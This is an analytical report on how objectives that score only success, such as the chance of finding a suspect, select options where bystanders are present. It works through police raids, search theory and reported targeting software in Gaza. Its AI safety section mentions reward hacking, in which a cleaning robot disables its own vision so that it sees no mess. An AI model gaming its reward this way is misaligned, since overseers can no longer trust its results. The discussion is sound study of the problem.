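# Objectives that select for harm to bystanders

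## What an operational objective counts and what it leaves out

A system that ranks its options by a single measure can harm people the measure doesn't count. Sometimes this happens by chance, but it happens regularly when the highest-scoring options are also the ones with bystanders nearby, because a system that works well will keep picking those options. This can happen even if nobody wants the harm and the measure is accurate.

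The search for a wanted person is a simple case. Suppose a police force, or software that advises one, scores every combination of place and hour by the chance that the suspect will be there, and officers go to whichever scores highest. People are more scattered by day than at night, when most are asleep. In *Percent of the population engaging in selected activities by time of day*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that 94.9% of Americans aged 15 and over were asleep at 3 a.m. on an average day in 2025, compared with 7.2% at 10 a.m. The figures don't cover location, but most people sleep at home, so the suspect's own address in the small hours should score at or near the top. The suspect's partner and children are asleep there too, but the score has no term for them.

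A dawn raid doesn't prove that anyone ranked the options this way, because police have other reasons for coming early. Two legal scholars interviewed for Northeastern University's *FBI raids happen in the early morning* (2025) said that surprise leaves less time to destroy evidence, resist or flee, that the agents' shift is just starting, and that a morning raid needs no extra authorization from a judge. But the suspect's presence also matters legally in the United States, where an arrest warrant lets officers enter his dwelling when they have "reason to believe" he is inside. Judges have often accepted an early hour as such a reason. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that test in a case where officers looking for a man named Bohannon had entered the home of a person named Dickson, and it concluded that they had reason to believe Bohannon was there. Other rules limit how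 officers may enter and how much force they may use, but this test does not depend on who else is asleep in the home.

Police could pursue the same suspect and still take other people into account when they rank their options for an arrest. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), in *Safeguarding Children of Arrested Parents* (2014), advises officers to find out beforehand whether a child is likely to be present, for instance by checking records of earlier visits or driving past to look for toys, and to consider postponing the arrest where timing is not critical. The CSA Centre (2026), a British centre of expertise on child sexual abuse, asks police to consider where and when to make an arrest so as to limit how many people are present.

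### Terms

An *operational objective* is the quantity a system or organisation uses in practice to rank its options, whatever its stated purpose. It can be a quota or a threshold. A call centre may exist to solve customers' problems, but if managers promote the staff who close the most calls per hour, its operational objective is calls closed per hour. This is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, as an exam mark is for a pupil's understanding.

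Suppose a navigation app ranks routes by travel time and, on a busy afternoon, sends a stream of cars down a residential street. The noise is a *side effect*, a change that an action causes but the objective leaves out. The residents and their pets are *bystanders*, people or animals that feel the effects of an action aimed elsewhere. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a system searches for high scores. An app that compares ten thousand routes will find a shortcut past the primary school that an app comparing three would usually miss by staying on the main roads.

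Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, define pressure more exactly as keeping only the candidates whose scores lie in the top fraction α, with pressure increasing as α shrinks towards zero. Pressure is separate from what the score contains. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), a scheme for classifying teams of AI research agents, classifies two systems with the same evaluator differently if their pressure differs. It also draws from earlier work the common finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimizer's intent.

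### Error, policy and selection

Bystanders are harmed in at least three ways that are easy to confuse. One is error. In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house in Atlanta before dawn. The agents smashed in the front door, set off a flashbang grenade and pointed guns at a couple before realising their mistake. A seven-year-old boy was also in the house. The team leader later blamed a personal GPS device, according to AP's *Supreme Court revives lawsuit from Atlanta family whose home was wrongly raided* (2025). The family sued, and the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) records that the Supreme Court let the suit continue.

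Harm to bystanders is a matter of policy when someone has foreseen it and decided to accept it. *Collateral Damage* (Tilley-Riley, 2016), an inquiry into police raids on homes in England, quotes guidance to magistrates on search warrants. Magistrates may ask whether children or vulnerable people are on the premises, but refusing a warrant for that reason would seem to be "an abuse of a Justice's discretion". Somebody had considered these people and concluded that magistrates should issue the warrant anyway and let the police decide how to carry out the search.

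An objective can select for harm to bystanders without anyone making a mistake or deciding to harm them. When the score is highest where bystanders are, anyone who chooses by score also chooses options with bystanders present. A *correlated harm* is a side effect that tends to be larger where the objective scores higher.

It is useful in practice to distinguish error, selection and bad policy because they have different remedies. Better information corrects error. A correct address would have spared the family in Atlanta. But better information does not prevent selection and can make it worse, since a more accurate forecast of a suspect's whereabouts sends officers more reliably to the sleeping household. A bad policy ends when someone with authority changes their mind, and for that to happen someone has to know about the harm. Tilley-Riley sent requests to all 39 English police forces and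 found that none collected the ages of people present at an arrest. Only two of the risk-assessment procedures that forces described mentioned children, and both put them in the same category as dogs. It is hard to call that a decision to accept harm to children when nobody had counted them.

The rest of this report is about selection, but real cases usually mix it with error and policy, and the Atlanta raid seems to have involved all three. The agents went to that door because they had the wrong address. They had presumably chosen the hour with another household in mind, but at that hour a family was likely to be home. Whoever approved using a flashbang grenade in a home before dawn had accepted some risk to anyone else inside.

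### Goodhart's law, and how this problem differs

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for measures that lead people astray. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the law as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal, M the proxy and ξ the discrepancy between them. Picking the options with the highest M favours both a high G and a high ξ. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, the law is weak. If very large discrepancies are common compared with very large values of G, they dominate among the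 options with the highest M, and among those options a higher M goes with a lower G. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms: the correlation between proxy and goal may be imperfect, the search may reach extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds, the link may not be causal, or someone may exploit the proxy on purpose.

None of this has to happen in the hunt for a suspect. The score is the chance of finding him, and officers go where it is highest and find him. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the label "no Goodhart" for a proxy that stays informative during optimization while the goal rises to its maximum. This score may well qualify when the goal is finding people, but the search damages something that nobody was measuring.

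A critic could answer that this is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law in which the stated goal leaves out harm to bystanders. If the real goal is to find the suspect without hurting anyone else, then G = M − cH, where H is the harm to bystanders and c is how much each unit of it matters. The discrepancy ξ is then cH, and once cH rises faster than M, increasing M further lowers G. Maier and colleagues make the general point that when a proxy omits features that matter to the goal, optimization can give up arbitrarily large amounts of them for arbitrarily small gains in score.

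The algebra is right, but it does not show how the failure looks to whoever runs the system. An auditor who compares predictions with arrests will find that they agree. Refining the prediction, the natural repair for a bad proxy, does not fix the failure. Here ξ is harm to the people who share the suspect's address, not random error.

### Side effects as a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "negative side effects", or damage that an objective doesn't mention, among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In the paper's example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water standing in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything worth protecting.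 An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the rest, so the system may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. Similarly, in a search for a suspect, a system that scores only whether he is found would rank a 93% chance of catching him among his sleeping children above a 92% chance of catching him alone in a car park.

Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to designers formalising "perform task X" when they should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". People seldom spell out those constraints when they give orders to other people, and the people carrying out the orders don't always supply them. IACP cites a California survey, published in 2002, in which officers in only 13% of agencies asked about dependent children every time they made an arrest.

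Amodei and colleagues (2016) distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes, for example, might disable its own vision so that it finds none. In the vase example, the box does reach the other side of the room, just as the officers do find their man, so side effects are closer to the problem discussed here. Amodei and colleagues add that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms to outsiders. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. One remedy they sketch is to penalize any change to the environment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, still cite the paper for the point that useful systems can cause harm despite their developers' intentions.

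Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want. That argument is about haphazard disruption, as when a robot's path happens to have a vase in it, though most paths do not. It does not carry over to the children, who are at the suspect's address because they live there with him.

### Three rules from the law of war

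The law of armed conflict spells out constraints of the kind that designers tend to leave unstated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) identifies three basic rules on how parties may fight. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets them out, and they also bind parties as customary law in both international and internal conflicts.

Under the rule of *distinction*, the parties must tell civilians from combatants and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Some civilian deaths are therefore lawful. The *Guide to Humanitarian Law* points out that the law gives no formula for how many, so commanders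 have to judge. *Precautions in attack* require constant care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning unless circumstances rule it out. Commanders must abort an attack that would break any of these three rules.

The rule of distinction guards mainly against error, and proportionality limits policy. The duty of precaution bears most directly on selection, because it obliges a commander to compare one option with another. An attack on a family home at 3 a.m. might pass the proportionality test even if the target would be alone in his car at noon. The duty of precaution requires the commander to consider attacking the car instead, if waiting is feasible. The ICRC's online casebook cites Article 57(3) of the Protocol for a related duty. When attackers can choose between objectives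 that offer a similar military advantage, they must select the one that endangers civilians least. A system that ranks strikes only by the chance of finding the target fixes the place and hour before anyone has compared the options. Software used in Gaza reportedly ranked strikes this way, by flagging when suspects had reached their family homes.

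## How choosing for one event also chooses the people near it

An invented case shows the arithmetic behind such a ranking. A police team has a warrant for one man. Officers can go to his home before dawn, wait on a street he takes to work, or go to a closed yard where he sometimes works alone.

| Option | Chance of finding the suspect | Bystanders present | Average attempts per arrest | Bystanders exposed per arrest |
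|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home before dawn | 0.90 | 4 | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| Street on the way to work | 0.70 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Closed work yard | 0.55 | 0 | 1.82 | 0 |

A team that ranks these options by the chance of finding him goes to the home, where his partner and three children are asleep. Exposure here means the number of bystanders present at an attempt, whether or not anyone is harmed.

The team could defend its choice by saying that a reliable option needs fewer attempts. A second try on the street exposes a second passer-by, so the fair comparison is exposure per successful arrest. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before, the first success comes on attempt k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, uses this formula for a person who keeps glancing around for an object. The average number of attempts is then 1/p, and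 with b bystanders at each attempt the exposure per arrest is b/p. The home's reliability makes little difference, because attempts on the street would have to fail more than three times in four before they exposed as many people per arrest as the home does.

This leaves out how the suspect might react to a failed attempt. He may hear of it and leave town, in which case a 0.90 chance on the first try is much better than a 0.55 chance. But a team that finds an empty yard is less likely to have alerted him than one that has broken down his front door. If failures don't change his habits and the three chances are independent, the police can try the yard first, then the street, and the home only if both fail. They would catch him almost 99% of the time and expose one bystander on average, compared with 90% and four bystanders for a single visit to the home.

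*Gutsanovi v. Bulgaria* (2013), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerns a real arrest much like the first option. At about 6.30 a.m. on 31 March 2010, some twenty minutes before sunrise, police went to the house of Borislav Gutsanov, a politician in Varna whom they suspected of misappropriating public funds. His wife, their two young daughters and a night watchman were also on the property. According to the government, the officers' superiors had warned them an hour earlier that Gutsanov kept a pistol at home. The plan called for five teams to arrest five suspects simultaneously, which would favour an hour when all five were likely to be at a known address. The court found that the police had planned and carried out the operation without considering that his wife and daughters might be there or that he had no history of violence. It later repeated in *A. v. Russia* that police must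 consider whether children might be present when they plan an arrest of this kind.

### What a wider search adds

Police who choose among three options are doing a limited search, whereas software could score every address and hour connected with the man. The effect of comparing more options depends on how the score is correlated with the number of bystanders.

The simplest model assumes that the two are *jointly normal*. Each follows a bell curve, and the average count changes in a straight line as the score rises. The correlation ρ measures how closely they move together, from 1 (in lockstep) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (in opposite directions). Let μ be the average number of bystanders over all the options and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies. Then the count at any one option is

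count = μ + ρσz + ε

where z is how far the option's score lies above average, in standard deviations, and ε is whatever part of the count has nothing to do with the score. The police choose the option with the highest z. Since ε played no part in that choice, it averages out to zero among the options they choose, and the expected count is

μ + ρσm(n)

where n is the number of options compared and m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard bell curve. Statisticians call the second quantity that comes along with a top score its *concomitant*. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits the result to David and Galambos and puts it to a quite different use, which is finding the best matches in large databases quickly.

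With an average of three bystanders and a standard deviation of two, the expected number at the chosen option is as follows.

| Options compared | m(n) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.2 | 3 | −0.2 |

In the column for ρ = 0.5, the rows differ only in how many options the police compared. The objective, the town and the suspect stay the same. As the police compare more options, each standard deviation they gain in score adds one bystander, because ρσ is 1.

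m(n) grows slowly with n. Going from a thousand options to a million would raise the expected number of bystanders only from 6.2 to about 7.9. Most of the harm from selection therefore appears at small n, and comparing just ten options already raises the expected number to about one and a half times the average. For very large n, m(n) approaches √(2 log n), using the natural logarithm. Pham relies on this limit, which suits huge numbers of options but overstates the effect for small ones. At n = 100 it gives 3.03 instead of the correct 2.51.

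With ρ = 0, the search is no more dangerous than picking an option at random, which still exposes three people each time. With a negative ρ, searching harder protects bystanders. This would happen with a man who sleeps alone in a van and sees his family only at unpredictable times, because the better the police can predict where he is, the more likely he is to be alone.

The result holds on average, but individual cases vary widely. In the model with ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the bystander count at the chosen option is about 1.8, only slightly below the 2 for all options. When police choose from ten options, about one choice in five still has fewer bystanders than the average place. Someone reviewing a single raid could not tell whether the house was crowded because of the ranking or by chance. They would need to compare many chosen options with the ones the police passed over.

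### Where the bell curve misleads

The last figure in the table, −0.2 people, is impossible. Even before anyone chooses, a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 puts about 7% of places below zero. Real counts are whole numbers. Many are small, and a few are very large, such as those at a block of flats or a wedding.

The model also treats the options as independent draws, but some are nearly identical, such as the suspect's bedroom at 3 a.m. and the same bedroom at 3.15. A thousand rows in a database may amount to a few dozen distinct choices, so the relevant n can be much smaller than the number the software reports.

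A more serious limitation is that one correlation describes the whole range of scores, while a hard search uses only the top of it. Suppose that in a town with a thousand places the number of bystanders is unrelated to the score, except that the ten highest-scoring places are all crowded family homes with nine bystanders each. The correlation over the whole town is then only about 0.08. The formula predicts 3.6 bystanders at the chosen place, but the police find nine. The formula can also predict too many bystanders. Score and crowding may rise together almost everywhere, but the highest-scoring option may be the suspect's appointment with his probation officer, which he attends alone. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) accordingly treats dependence among extreme values as a separate question.

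If the average number of bystanders keeps rising with the score, comparing more options of the same kind raises the expected exposure, whatever the shape of the distributions. Estimating that exposure requires knowing how many bystanders are present in the options with scores near the top. Records from a weaker search may provide little evidence about this, because a weaker search seldom found such options.

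Maier and colleagues see a similar difficulty in Goodhart's law. They argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. The problem here is somewhat easier because people can count bystanders, at least roughly. Police could therefore have a stronger program rank the options and, without acting on any of them, check who would have been present.

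### Searching where the people are

So far the police have known a good deal about the man they are looking for. Suppose instead they know only that he is somewhere in town. Their search still leads them towards other people, so the risk is not spread evenly.

If half the places in town hold one person and half hold nine, the average place holds five. But nine out of every ten people are in the larger groups, so the average person is in a group of (9 × 9 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 8.2. Picking a person at random favors larger groups, because a place with nine people has nine chances to come up. This is called *size-biased sampling*. *The Inspection Paradox is Everywhere* (Downey, 2015) calls it the inspection paradox and gives the example of a college that reports an average class size of 31 while its students report an average of 56.

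Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox*, showed that the average people experience equals the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + variance/mean². In the invented town that is 5 × (1 + 16/25), or 8.2 again. At the State University of New York at Stony Brook, the 737 classes in the spring of 1974 had an average of 40.5 students, but the average student was in a class of 147. In the music department the two figures were 55 and 659. The gap comes entirely from variation in class size, so there would have been none if all classes had been the same size.

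If the police know only that a suspect is one of the people in town, they should expect to find him in a group of 8.2 on average, including about seven others. Ranking places by how likely they are to contain him makes this worse. Each nine-person place is nine times as likely to contain him as each one-person place, so the nine-person places fill the top half of the list. Officers who start at the top will find a group of nine at each place in that half.

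Recorded numbers can exaggerate this effect. Feld and Grofman also found that students in larger classes were less likely to attend, and a register of residents can likewise include people who are not at home. The suspect may also be unlike other people, since someone in hiding has reason to avoid company.

Search theory, the mathematics of where to look for something, directs a searcher to the same crowded places. It began in the Second World War, when the US Navy needed to use ships and aircraft efficiently against submarines. Bernard Koopman wrote up the results in a 1946 report, which was still listed as confidential when he published a reworked version of one of its chapters (Koopman, 1957).

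Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's simplest model. A stationary target is in one of two regions, with areas A₁ and A₂, and the searcher believes it is in each with probability p₁ and p₂ respectively. Because real searches are untidy, the model assumes that the searcher covers the ground somewhat at random and sometimes goes over the same spot twice. If the target is in a region, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−c), where the coverage c is the area swept divided by the area of the region. Returns diminish because later sweeps increasingly overlap earlier ones.

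A little more sweeping in region i therefore raises the overall chance of success in proportion to (pᵢ/Aᵢ) × e^(−cᵢ). At the start both coverages are zero, so the searcher should begin in the region with the higher target probability per unit area, p/A. All the effort should stay there until diminishing returns make further sweeping no more productive than in the other region. After that, the searcher divides the effort so that further sweeping stays equally productive in both.

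For example, one district of one square kilometre has 9,000 residents and another of the same size has 1,000. If the suspect is equally likely to be any of them, he is in the dense district with probability 0.9 and in the sparse one with probability 0.1. The best plan sends every officer to the dense district until they have swept 2.2 times its area, because e^(−2.2) is about one ninth, the ratio of the two probabilities. By then they have an 80% chance of having found him and have not searched the sparse district.

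Morse, who headed the Navy's wartime operations research group, wrote a guide to search theory for planners of urban public safety. When effort is limited, areas below a certain probability density get no coverage. Morse calls this "a highly discriminatory search plan", meaning that it is selective about where to look. In a town where probability follows population, selecting areas also determines which residents the police visit.

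A team searching for a stationary target doesn't need to plan all this in advance. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), which applies Koopman's theory to the hunt for the missing airliner MH370, explains that planning in stages, with the probabilities updated after each failure, works just as well as planning the whole search at the outset. So officers who go each morning to whatever looks most promising per hour of effort can be following the optimal plan without knowing the mathematics.

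Population alone determines the search order only if a person is equally easy to find everywhere. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives a more general rule, which is to start where the probability that the target is there, multiplied by the ease of detection, is highest. A man is harder to pick out in a crowd, which lowers the priority of dense districts. In the example, though, finding him would have to be nine times as hard in the dense district to cancel its advantage. Koopman also assumes that the target stays put, and Morse regarded the police search for a fugitive who keeps changing hiding places as a very different problem.

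Hong's main point is that such a plan maximizes the searcher's estimate of the chance of success, which may differ from the true chance. If the suspect is in the sparse district, the first phase of the search cannot find him, and the residents of the dense district have put up with it for nothing. The US Coast Guard's search and rescue software is based on the same kind of plan, but few people live on the open sea, so a search there can usually leave bystanders out of its objective without harming any.

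### Four ways harm and score can be linked

A correlation of 0.5 between score and bystanders can have several causes, and the cause affects how much the police would lose by sparing people. It helps to ask what would happen to the score if the bystanders went somewhere else.

In some searches, the target has no link to the people near it. When officers look for the suspect's car by its number plate, whether they find it beside a pedestrian or on an empty road is probably chance. Comparing more sightings of the car then makes no difference to bystanders' exposure. An officer may still injure a pedestrian, and the police might reduce that risk by changing how they stop cars, but not by changing how they rank sightings.

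Raising the score can also use up a resource that bystanders need. Every officer posted around the house improves the odds of catching the man and leaves one fewer to answer emergency calls. The people harmed may live across town, so a count of those present at the arrest would miss them. This link best fits the lopsided trade-off that Maier and colleagues warn about. An eighth officer at the back gate might add only half a percentage point to the chance of an arrest, while still being unavailable for emergency calls. Putting more officers on shift would ease the conflict, as would limiting how many one warrant may tie up.

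The home before dawn is different because the link there is a common cause. The suspect and his family are both home because it is night, not because of each other. If his partner takes the children to their grandparents for the weekend, he is still in bed at 3 a.m. and the chance of finding him is still 0.90. The police could wait for that weekend, and the only drawback would be the delay. Software that ranks only by the chance of success would rank the two nights equally, so even a rule that only breaks ties in favour of the emptier house would prevent some of the harm. It wouldn't prevent all of it, because many families never go away and some warrants are urgent.

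Finally, the bystanders can themselves be the *cue*, the sign that tells the searcher where to look. Suppose the suspect moves between several addresses and the police know only that he visits wherever his children are staying. When officers see the children arrive at a house, its score goes up, and when the children leave, it goes down again. If the officers wait until the children have gone, they lose their best evidence of where he is. With a camera that is better at spotting the children, armed officers will more reliably go to the house the children are in. The search by population density also uses bystanders as a cue, since there would be no reason to start in the dense district if its residents moved out. Fishing crews use dolphins in the same way to find tuna.

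A correlation alone cannot distinguish a common cause from a cue. That requires comparing nights when the family is home with nights when they are away, at the same address and hour, to see whether the suspect is home as often. The score also needs checking, because a program may have learned to rely on the family's phones or car even though the suspect would have been home without the family. In that case the program doesn't need this cue, and giving it another source of information about the suspect might remove the link between its score and the family's presence.

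In real searches, the same clue often bears on both the chance of finding the target and the risk to bystanders. Suppose an officer looking for a man to arrest sees toys in a garden. The toys suggest that children may be inside, which is a reason to come back another day. They also suggest that this is his family's house, which raises the chance of finding him. If the objective counts only the chance of finding him, the toys become a reason to go in. If the police have no other way to find him, sparing the children will reduce their chance of an arrest. Someone then has to decide how much of that chance to give up, either by giving each bystander a weight in the objective or by capping the harm.

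## The military case: suspects located in their family homes

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reports that software flagged men as they reached their family homes. It covers the first weeks of Israel's war in Gaza, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with the software spoke to Abraham anonymously. The Israeli army denies much of what they said.

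According to the officers, the army used one program to decide whom to attack and others to decide when and where. The first, Lavender, drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on features they shared with known members. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% correct. After that, the officers said, the army had them treat Lavender's output almost as an order. For junior suspects they checked only that the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds.

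"Where's Daddy?" and similar programs then tracked thousands of listed people at once. When a listed man entered his family's house, the software alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The bombs usually fell at night, when the whole family was home.

The officers said the army did this because it was convenient. Everyone in Gaza had a house they could be associated with, so the surveillance system could link a name to an address automatically. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," said an officer the article calls A., adding that the army did so "as a first option". On this account, the operational objective was roughly to locate and kill as many listed men as possible with the least effort. Their families did not count towards this objective, although officers also had to check the expected collateral damage.

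An alert that goes off only when a man comes home excludes other places instead of just ranking them below his home. In the invented police case, the team could see the street and the work yard on its list before choosing the house. An officer working from these alerts would see only houses, and even with hundreds to pick from, he would rarely find one without a family inside.

The link between the target and the bystanders looks like a common cause, because a suspect and his children sleep at the same address. The article doesn't report that the software followed relatives to find him, which would have made them a cue. So the army could in principle have waited until he was somewhere else, but it would have had to find him there. According to the officers, striking him at home saved that effort.

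Officers were also under pressure from superiors, who shouted "Bring us more targets," according to B., a senior officer. On days with too few targets, he said, the army lowered the rating needed for a strike, and at times Lavender then began marking police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to have made alone.

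Adding names to the target list produces more alerts and so more strikes, but it doesn't necessarily change how many bystanders are present at each one. Lowering the threshold for listing someone makes it more likely that the target is not a militant. Neither change explains why targets' families are present at the strikes.

### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement to the Guardian, which ran its own story on Lavender. The IDF denied having any AI system that identifies members of terrorist groups or predicts who belongs to one. It said the system reporters described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in its directives.

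In the same statement, the IDF said that commanders assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage of each strike individually, not by category, using the information they have beforehand. It said it does not attack when the expected harm would be excessive, and that it chooses munitions after considering the building, its surroundings and the civilians nearby. It also said that bombs without guidance kits are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate the release point to make them precise, and that the clear majority of the munitions it uses are precision-guided. It said it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) has the same text with an extra opening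 sentence, which calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributes others to a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law. The army also denied to +972 that any kill list existed and described its software as "auxiliary tools".

The army blames Hamas for the presence of civilians. It says Hamas places fighters and military assets among the population, uses civilians as human shields, and fights from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities.

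Abraham's sources agreed with some of this. They said that Hamas digs tunnels under hospitals and schools, that its fighters travel in ambulances, and that many Israeli strikes kill civilians as a result. But several distinguished those strikes from the systematic bombing of listed men at home, in which they said the army routinely chose to strike a man inside a civilian household from which no military activity took place. If they are right, Hamas's tactics may explain the deaths around a tunnel or a command post but not those in a junior member's house. The IDF points out in its statement that a member of an organized armed group is a lawful target, and his being at home doesn't by itself change that. The legal argument is therefore about proportionality and precautions.

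The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that the head of the data science centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave in Tel Aviv in 2023. In footage obtained by +972, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but he insisted that people make the final decision. UPI (2024) reported that, days after the investigation appeared, an IDF spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

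The evidence for the home tracking is thinner. The article relies on the officers' word for it, and the IDF's statement to the Guardian did not address whether software alerts anyone when a man gets home. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that the army bombed junior men on a large scale only in the first week or two. Another said that some weeks later, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

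### Selection and the other explanations

Even if the officers' account is broadly right, selection is only one explanation of why so many families died, and the article contains material for at least four others.

Critics of the technology most readily point to error as the explanation. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. A man might lend his phone to his son or brother, and the army would then bomb the wrong person at home with his family.

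A rough calculation shows how much of the harm misidentification could account for. A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians in it. Suppose 100 such houses were struck, everyone inside died, and Lavender was right about 90 of the listed men. Those 90 strikes would kill 900 civilians. The ten mistaken strikes would kill 110, because the listed man would be a civilian too. Perfect identification would have prevented 110 of the 1,010 civilian deaths, about 11%. Misidentification would account for half the deaths only if nearly half the listed men were civilians.

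The army's 10% error estimate may well be too low. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and the threshold kept changing. On several occasions the target had already left when the bomb fell, which adds to the share of harm due to error. Even so, error would have to be several times as common as the army's check suggested to cause more of the harm than the choice to strike people at home. The two also compound each other, since the software tracked men until they came home, whether or not they had been correctly identified.

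The choice of munition affects how many of the people present die. Three of the sources said that the army killed junior operatives only with unguided bombs, to save the more expensive ones, and C., another intelligence officer, said that this usually meant destroying the whole house on top of its occupants. A smaller weapon might have spared the neighbours, and perhaps someone at the far end of the house, but the family would still have been inside. The shortage of expensive bombs also protected some people. Killing someone in a tall building would have required a precise "floor bomb", which the army did not want to use on a junior operative, so it left him alone. According to +972, CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the Israeli air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. That leaves a small majority guided, which is consistent with the IDF's statement that most were.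 The estimate is not specific to strikes on the homes of junior suspects.

Permissive rules explain more. In earlier wars, the sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, because it regarded this as an especially brutal way to kill someone. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target of this kind and, according to two sources, accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member. Few of these strikes could have gone ahead without that decision. But the rule also allowed the army to attack these men when they were alone, so it doesn't by itself explain why the army found them at home so often. When commanders briefly tightened the limit on civilian deaths, B. said, attacks became "really difficult" because whole families were at home. This is perhaps the article's best evidence for selection, since it suggests that most of the strikes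 available to the army would have hit families.

B.'s remark also shows that the officers knew about the families, so Gaza is a poor example of unnoticed harm. The method used to find the men located them with their families, and the rules allowed officers to attack anyway.

Revenge may also have played a part. All six sources said that the massacres and kidnappings of 7 October had greatly influenced the army's policy on when to fire and how many civilian deaths to accept. D., an intelligence officer, thought that the permissiveness "had an element of revenge", but stressed that nobody had told them explicitly that this was the aim. If harming families had been a goal in itself, officers would probably have preferred the fuller of two houses when both men were equally easy to find, and none of the sources reports that. One source said that the mass strikes on junior men stopped mainly to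 save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. That doesn't settle whether revenge was a motive, because an army seeking revenge may also need to save bombs. Anger more plausibly loosened the rules, by making commanders willing to approve attacks that they would once have refused.

### What the casualty figures can and can't show

According to UN figures quoted by +972, more than half of the people killed in the first month of the war, 6,120 in all, belonged to 1,340 families, an average of four to five deaths per family. Many of these families were wiped out inside their homes, and the proportion of entire families bombed at home was much higher than in the 2014 war.

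Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, later documented at least 5,139 civilian deaths in 606 incidents over 25 days in October 2023. More than nine in ten of the women and children it counted died in residential buildings.

One would expect both counts if the army waited for men to come home, but also if it flattened a street to reach a tunnel or bombed the wrong address. People sheltering from air raids also spend most of their time indoors, so a high share of deaths in residential buildings doesn't by itself show that anyone preferred to strike there.

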